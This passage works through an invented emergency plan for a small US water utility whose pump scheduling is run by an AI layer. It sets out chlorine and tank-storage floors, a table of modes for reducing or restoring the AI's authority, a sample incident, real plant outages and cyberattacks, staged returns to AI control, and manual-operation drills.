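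When the supplier restores the model, the plant should treat it as a new version and test it in shadow mode and advisory-only mode before letting it act. After the June suspension, a customer who reconnected Fable 5 on 1 July without this testing would have relied on a service that now passed some tasks to a different model.

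## A worked emergency plan for a water utility

A water utility can use the same emergency plan when a supplier withdraws a model, a gauge sticks, or operators no longer trust a schedule. The town, equipment and figures in the plan below are invented, but the chlorine limits come from US law and the advice on manual operation comes from real utilities.

### How utilities use AI

Some of the most extensive use of AI in water treatment is in South Korea. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation from the state water company, describes AI at 43 plants. Every one to five minutes, learned models set the doses of chlorine and coagulant (a chemical that makes dirt clump together), the valve openings and the equipment schedules. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* claims that better pump operation cuts electricity use by more than 5%. Both documents call the plants autonomous,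 but Asia Today's *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다…휴머노이드 전환까지 추진*, a Korean report from May 2026, says the company currently uses AI to assist people and hopes to reach full autonomy within four years.

Utilities in the United States are more cautious. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a 2023 survey, found that 12 of 49 large utilities had used some form of AI, mostly in experiments or for part of a task. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, still describes AI adoption as "almost nonexistent". Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that nearly half of the water utilities in a larger industry survey have no established priorities for governing AI use.

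Suppliers tend to present their products as advisory tools. WaterWorld's *Usalco launches digital solutions division to expand AI-driven water treatment optimization* describes software that lets operators test a dose on a model before they change anything. Alexander and Edwards (2026), in *Water utilities aren’t just adopting AI. They’re setting the standard*, count 107 AI projects at utilities worldwide in 2025, some of them customer-service chatbots. They insist that humans always make the decisions and that AI only gives recommendations. That claim is hard to reconcile with Shin's account of automatic dosing.

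### The invented town

The fictional utility supplies river water to a town of about 35,000 people in the United States. One plant filters and chlorinates the water. Three pumps, each with a capacity of 300 m³ an hour, lift it to a tank on a hill, and it flows from there to the town by gravity. The town uses 500 m³ an hour on average and 750 m³ an hour in the early evening.

The AI layer schedules the pumps to run mostly when electricity is cheap. It also recommends a chlorine dose, which an operator accepts or rejects. The conventional automation consists of local controllers that can run the pumps according to fixed tank levels, and a dosing pump that adds chlorine in proportion to the flow.

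### Floors for chlorine and pressure

eCFR's *§ 141.72 Disinfection*, the federal rule for systems that use surface water, does not allow the chlorine left in the water as it enters the network to stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. The plan stops delivery after 15 minutes, because in four hours the plant would send out 2,000 m³ of poorly protected water.

Besides meeting the 0.2 mg/L limit, the treatment as a whole must remove or inactivate 99.9% of cysts of the parasite *Giardia* and 99.99% of viruses. How much chlorine this takes depends on the water's temperature and acidity and on how long the chlorine is in contact with the water. The fictional plant therefore normally doses to 1.2 mg/L and raises an alarm if the level falls to 0.6 mg/L. A real utility would calculate both figures for its own plant.

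The upper limit is 4.0 mg/L, according to J. J. Keller's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2024), which reproduces the federal text. Federal regulators apply it to an annual average, so a single high reading does not necessarily break the rule. Some states are stricter. Pennsylvania DEP's collection of state rules, *SDRR by state*, shows that Alabama applies the limit at every point in the network, as does the plan. According to J. J. Keller's *General requirements*, a utility may exceed the limit for as long as an emergency requires. Under the plan, only the water-quality manager may authorize this.

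Pressure must stay at or above 20 psi (138 kPa) everywhere in the network. This minimum is customary in state rules and design standards but is not part of the federal disinfection rule. At lower pressures, polluted groundwater can enter through leaks, and fire engines may not get enough water from the hydrants.

### How much stored water the AI layer may use

The full tank holds 6,000 m³, of which the utility keeps 2,000 m³ for fires. If the plant stops producing, the rest lasts:

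**(stored water − fire reserve) ÷ hourly use = (6,000 − 2,000) ÷ 500 = 8 hours**

The eight hours are available only if the AI layer has kept the tank full. To save money, the model delays pumping until electricity gets cheaper. If it has let the tank fall to 3,500 m³, only three hours remain at average use and two at the evening peak. People would then have lost most of the time they need to respond to an emergency, even though nothing has gone wrong and every customer still has water.

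The service floor must therefore also limit the AI layer in normal operation. In the utility's drills, the slowest crew needed 95 minutes to get the plant running by hand. The plan allows three hours, roughly double, in case conditions are worse than in the drills. At a peak use of 750 m³ per hour, this requires 2,000 + (3 × 750) = 4,250 m³, which the utility rounds up to 4,500 m³.

| Water stored | Depth in the tank | Pressure at the tank's base | Time left at average use | Time left at peak use |
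|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m³ | 8.0 m | 11.4 psi | 8 h | 5 h 20 min |
| 4,500 m³ | 6.0 m | 8.5 psi | 5 h | 3 h 20 min |
| 3,500 m³ | 4.7 m | 6.6 psi | 3 h | 2 h |
| 2,000 m³ | 2.7 m | 3.8 psi | Fire reserve only | Fire reserve only |

The pressure column lets staff work out the water level from a simple gauge when the screens are down. *Back to Basics* (Trygar, 2022), a training course on running water plants by hand, recommends keeping such a chart at every tank and teaching operators the conversion, 2.31 feet of water per psi. The gauge must be accurate, because an error of 1 psi in this tank corresponds to about 530 m³, or an hour's supply.

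The local controllers enforce the floor by starting all three pumps at 4,500 m³, whatever the model commands. The model should plan to keep the volume above that level, because its demand forecast will sometimes be wrong. If the town could use 10% more than forecast for six hours, the model should keep another 300 m³ in storage. Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, designed a pump scheduler that allows for such errors. Such a scheduler does not have to be a learned model. In tests on a model of the network in Randers, Denmark, theirs kept within its limits better than schedulers with simpler treatments of error, at a comparable cost.

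The floor costs the fictional utility little. Suppose lifting a cubic metre takes 0.23 kWh and electricity is 10 cents per kWh cheaper at night. With a floor of 4,500 m³ instead of 3,500 m³, the pumps move 1,000 m³ a day at the higher daytime price. That adds $23 a day, or about $8,400 a year.

### The mode table

In the table, "quality floor" means 0.2 to 4.0 mg/L of chlorine in the water entering the network and at least 20 psi throughout it.

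| Mode | Entry criterion | Exit criterion | Service floor | Operator authority | Maximum duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control | Staged return completed | Any entry criterion for the next four modes | Quality floor; 4,500 m³ stored | Move to any mode with less AI authority; accept or reject dosing advice | 90 days, then 72 planned hours without AI |
| Advisory-only | Demand forecast wrong by over 15% for 1 hour, or unexpected new model version | Error under 8% for 24 hours and supervisor agrees; a new version needs a staged return | Quality floor; 4,500 m³ | Accept or reject each pump start | 7 days, then conventional automation |
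| Conventional automation | Tank gauges differ by 0.3 m, critical reading missing for 10 minutes, model silent for 5 minutes, or tank down to 4,500 m³ | Cause found and data validated, then staged return | Quality floor; 4,500 m³ | Change pump start and stop levels within fixed limits | 60 days, then managers decide whether to keep the model |
| Manual | Conventional automation fails, may be compromised, or looks unsafe to the operator | Automation passes a test and runs for 4 hours under watch | Quality floor, with hand tests every 30 minutes; 3,000 m³ | Run any pump; set chlorine between 0.6 and 4.0 mg/L | 72 hours with the utility's own staff, then with help from neighbours |
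| Protective shutdown: no water leaves the plant | Chlorine below 0.2 mg/L for 15 minutes or above 4.0 for 5 minutes, or suspected contamination | Cause found, two good hand tests 30 minutes apart, and water-quality manager resets | 20 psi; 2,000 m³ for fires | Stop delivery; cut off large users; no restart | Until 1 hour of usable water is left: 7 hours from a full tank at average use |
| Staged return | Cause found and data validated | 7 days in each of three stages without a new fault | Quality floor; 5,000 m³ | Go back a stage without approval | At least 21 days, at most 60 |

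The thresholds leave enough margin for the fallback to work, as do the switching thresholds for a distillation column. A real utility would have to work out its own thresholds.

Protective shutdown is the only mode that uses up the stored water by design. When an hour's supply is left, the manager has to choose between delivering water that may be unsafe and letting the network run empty. If only the chlorination has failed, the plant resumes delivery with the best dose that staff can manage by hand, and the utility tells residents to boil their water. An empty network would be worse, since it would leave no water for fighting fires and may draw in polluted groundwater. Boiling does not remove chemicals, so after a chemical spill in the river the plant stays shut, and the utility rations the remaining water and sends for tankers.

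Federal law addresses the same dilemma for systems that do not filter their water. These systems must have either backup disinfection equipment or an automatic shut-off that triggers when residual disinfectant falls below 0.2 mg/L. According to the eCFR, they must have the backup equipment if the state finds that a shut-off would create an unreasonable risk to health or interfere with firefighting.

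Manual mode requires qualified staff on shift. J. J. Keller's text requires qualified operators from a state register, and under eCFR's *§ 141.74 Analytical and monitoring requirements*, only a person approved by the state may take the official chlorine measurements. A helper from the roads department can read a tank gauge, but every shift, including the third night, needs someone approved to measure chlorine.

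### One evening, minute by minute

The incident begins on a weekday with the AI layer in control and one pump running. The tank loses 450 m³ an hour, in line with the model's plan.

| Time | What happens | Mode | Water stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | The analyser that triggers a shutdown shows 0.15 mg/L of chlorine | AI control | 5,775 m³ |
| 16:19 | The operator's hand test shows 1.2 mg/L; she blocks the shutdown for two hours | AI control | 5,710 m³ |
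| 16:40 | A technician clears a blocked sample tube, and the operator ends the block | AI control | 5,550 m³ |
| 17:00 | The main tank gauge freezes at 7.2 m; nobody notices | AI control | 5,400 m³ |
| 17:30 | The second gauge shows 6.9 m; the local controllers take over and start the other two pumps | Conventional automation | 5,175 m³ |
| 17:38 | The supervisor phones and asks for AI control back; the operator refuses | Conventional automation | 5,195 m³ |
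| 18:00 | The technician measures the depth with a tape: 7.0 m | Conventional automation | 5,250 m³ |
| 18:10 | The control server fails and all three pumps stop; a separate flow alarm sounds | Manual | 5,275 m³ |
| 18:35 | The first pump runs by hand, with the dosing pump at its recorded setting | Manual | 4,960 m³ |
| 18:52 | All three pumps run, and a hand test shows 1.1 mg/L | Manual | 4,835 m³ |

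The chlorine alarm was false, and without the hand test the plant would have stopped delivering water at 16:25, just before the evening peak. The plan gives the operator a form of break-glass access. After a hand test with a good result, the operator can block the shutdown for up to two hours, with a new test every 30 minutes.

The supervisor's request was understandable. It was the second alarm in 80 minutes, the first had been false, and running two extra pumps at the evening price cost about $14 an hour more than waiting until night. The operator replied that two gauges disagreed and nobody knew which was right. Under the plan, when the operator and supervisor disagree about how much authority the AI should have, the mode that gives it less stays in force until that mode's exit criterion is met. The supervisor may order a move further away from AI control but can't order a return to it,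 so the operator could refuse the request without having to persuade him.

If she had given in, the model would have gone back to one pump, still relying on the frozen gauge. By 18:10 the tank would have held about 320 m³ less, enough for 25 minutes at peak use. The evening would still have ended well, because the tank was far above its floor. If the tank had already been down to 3,500 m³ when the server failed, a crew as slow as the one that took 95 minutes would have had 25 minutes to spare.

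The same rule would not work for protective shutdown, where the more drastic mode isn't always safer. If the supervisor wants to stop delivery and the operator doesn't, they follow the measured criterion. Until it is met, delivery continues with a hand test every 15 minutes.

The tape measure was also necessary because the two gauges differed by just 0.2 m at 18:00. That is only 0.3 psi at the base of the tank, too small a difference for an ordinary pressure gauge to show which one was right.

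### What happened at real plants

The later part of the fictional evening draws on real incidents, though none of the published accounts attributes the failure to an AI layer. Trygar describes a large wastewater plant, which he calls Zulu City, whose control computer failed at about 17:00. The screens froze on an image of normal operation, the local controllers received no more commands, and the equipment stopped. Two operators in succession skipped their rounds. At 06:00 a trainee asked why the plant was so quiet and smelled so bad. The plant needed more than three days to recover. If the fictional utility overlooked a stopped plant for those 13 hours, even a full tank would run dry, including its fire reserve.

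Another of Trygar's cases went much better. Lightning badly damaged the control system at a drinking-water plant he calls X-Ray while the newest and youngest operator was alone on shift. He followed the written procedures, kept up the pressure and the chemical feeds, and said the instructions were easy. Trygar wants such procedures to be simple enough for a new employee working alone. He also recommends a hand switch wired directly to the pump's relay; a switch that works through the local controller would have been useless at 18:10. He further recommends a printed record of normal settings for different times of day.

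In March 2026, criminals disabled the control system of the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, which serves about 80,000 people. Staff read gauges by hand for 16 hours, and the attack did not affect water supply or quality, according to National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* (2026). Replacing the server took more than two weeks.

A larger test came in late July, when attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota within two days. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities kept running by hand, but in the city of Braham the well and the treatment plant shut down until operators restored them. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) adds that some utilities in the affected states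 told residents to boil their water. These cases are good evidence that manual operation can work for hours or days. They are weaker evidence for plants where a learned model has run the pumps for years, because the operators in these cases may have had more recent practice at manual operation.

### Returning control to the AI layer

The fictional utility leaves manual mode the next afternoon but keeps the AI layer off. Its technicians have found that the local controllers stop the pumps when the server stops responding, as at Zulu City, and have reprogrammed them to follow their own level rules instead. The controllers pass a test and run for four hours under supervision.

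A staged return can't begin until engineers have found the cause. They treat the failure as a possible attack until they have ruled one out, and then trace it to a failing disk in the server. Next they validate the data. The frozen gauge produced 70 minutes of false readings before the server failed, so they search the past three months of data for other periods when readings stopped changing, and find nine shorter ones. The model had learned from these false readings, so the engineers remove them and retrain it. The retrained model is a new version, as a model restored after a supplier shut-off may also be.

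Each of the three stages lasts at least a week:

1. **Shadow mode.** The local controllers run the pumps, and engineers check the model's schedules.
2. **Advice.** Operators see each proposed pump start and accept or reject it, with a reason.
3. **Partial authority.** The model controls one of the three pumps, on day shifts only, and must keep at least 5,000 m³ in the tank.

Checking a schedule in shadow mode takes some care, because the real tank reflects what the local controllers did. Engineers have to calculate the level that the model's schedule would have produced, hour by hour:

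**next level = present level + water the model would have pumped − water the town used**

Suppose the real tank holds 5,200 m³ after three hours in which the model would have run one fewer pump. Under the model's schedule, it would have held 900 m³ less, or 4,300 m³, which is below the floor. The model fails the stage, even though the real tank stayed above the floor. A quiet week contains few hard cases, so the engineers also replay old data from a heatwave and a burst main.

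Chlorine advice takes longer to check because water can need a day or more to reach the furthest taps, so a wrong dose shows up there long after the decision. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026), an account by the developers of a learned chlorine controller, says they developed it in simulation because nobody can experiment on a live network. The fictional utility keeps its dosing model in an advisory role permanently.

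If any entry criterion is met during the return, the model goes back to shadow mode and the week starts again. After 60 days without a successful return, the managers have to decide whether to replace the model or give it up. Without this deadline, the utility might pay for a system that stays in testing for years.

The return takes at least five weeks, including two weeks for a new server. Delayed pumping saves the fictional utility about $35 a day, so the wait costs around $1,200, which is not a good financial reason to shorten it. The pressure would be greater at a larger plant. The Korea Herald's *K-water brings AI water management tech to Vietnam* gives the company's own estimate of savings as 11 billion won a year across 43 plants. That is about $500 per plant per day, or over $17,000 in five weeks. Managers should settle the length of each stage before an incident, when there are no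 daily losses to pressure them into shortening it.

### Measuring readiness

The plan assumes that staff can do what the manual row requires. The colonoscopy studies do not establish how much skill people lose when they work with AI, so a utility has to measure its own staff's skills.

*Time to safe manual control* runs from the loss of automation until the pumps keep up with demand and a hand test shows chlorine within the limits. In the incident it was 42 minutes. The utility bases the storage floor on its slowest drill and raises it if a later crew takes longer. It also records mistakes, because starting the pumps in 30 minutes with the wrong chlorine dose is no better than taking 50 minutes to do it correctly.

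The share of operators who have practised running the plant by hand also matters, but it doesn't show whether every shift includes one of them. Suppose nine of the utility's 12 operators have practised in the past year, and two work each shift. If managers draw up the rota without regard to practice, both operators will be unpractised on about one shift in 22. If only six have practised, it's almost one shift in four. Managers can prevent this at no cost by pairing each unpractised operator with a practised one.

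Utilities can make drills more demanding in steps. Trygar advises starting with table-top exercises, in which staff talk through a scenario, rather than a full shutdown of the control system. He suggests including older operators who remember working without it. On 8 July 2026, about three weeks before the attacks in Minnesota, the US Environmental Protection Agency held a national exercise that it described as "A Day without SCADA" (EPA, 2026). SCADA is the usual name for the computer systems that monitor and control such plants. Over two hours, utilities worked through a simulated loss of remote control, cloud services, email and internet telephones, under steadily worsening conditions.

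An announced drill does not test whether anyone would notice the failure, which was the problem at Zulu City. A trainer could test this by freezing one display on a simulator without warning and timing how long the operator takes to question it.

### Proving 72 hours without AI

One proposal, developed mainly for chemical plants, would require operators of hazardous facilities to prove that they can run them for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed error limits. Its supporters argue that many organisations promise a human fallback they have never tested. Three days is long enough to involve every shift, several handovers and tired staff, whereas a four-hour drill may show only what the best crew can do in ordinary working hours.

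Running a water utility for 72 hours without AI is a very different test from running it for 72 hours without automation, because the local controllers still run the pumps. The fictional utility loses about $105 in savings over the three days and takes little risk, so the mode table can require such a test every 90 days. The model runs in shadow mode throughout and can resume control without the full staged return if its version has not changed and no fault has appeared.

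Every AI tool has to be off during the test, including any that filters alarms or recommends doses. The test should also be held in bad weather at least once a year. According to Shin, operators who set chemical doses from laboratory tests need over 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality. A test held over three dry days would not show whether the fictional utility's staff can keep up when a storm muddies the river.

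Running everything by hand for 72 hours is much more expensive. Two extra people around the clock at $50 an hour would cost $7,200, and every hour gives them another chance to set a wrong dose. The utility's live manual drills last four hours. It tests the 72-hour case only on paper, by checking that it has enough approved staff, chemicals and fuel for three days.

The 72-hour figure is somewhat arbitrary. Minot needed a new server for over two weeks, and the government's suspension of a commercial model in June 2026 lasted 18 days. A utility that passes the 72-hour test has shown its staff can take over and hand over between shifts, but it still needs a rota and a budget for the following weeks.

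### When a drill does more harm than good

A live manual drill can itself cause a loss of supply. Someone may close the wrong valve, and pressure in part of the town may fall below 20 psi. Suppose a real emergency forces the utility into manual mode once in ten years, and regular practice reduces the chance of losing supply when that happens from 20% to 5%. Practice then prevents 0.015 failures a year. If each live drill has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a similar failure, four drills a year cause 0.008 failures and are worth doing, but eight cause 0.016, slightly more than they prevent.

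These probabilities are guesses, and few utilities would have the data to replace them, but the calculation is still a reason to make each drill safer before adding more. The fictional utility holds live drills only in the daytime, outside peak hours and with at least 5,500 m³ in the tank. The crew takes over one pump at a time while the local controllers keep running the others. A second approved operator watches the pressure and the chlorine and can end the drill without asking anyone. If this reduces the risk to 1 in 5,000 per drill, eight drills a year cause 0.0016 failures a year, about a tenth of what they prevent.
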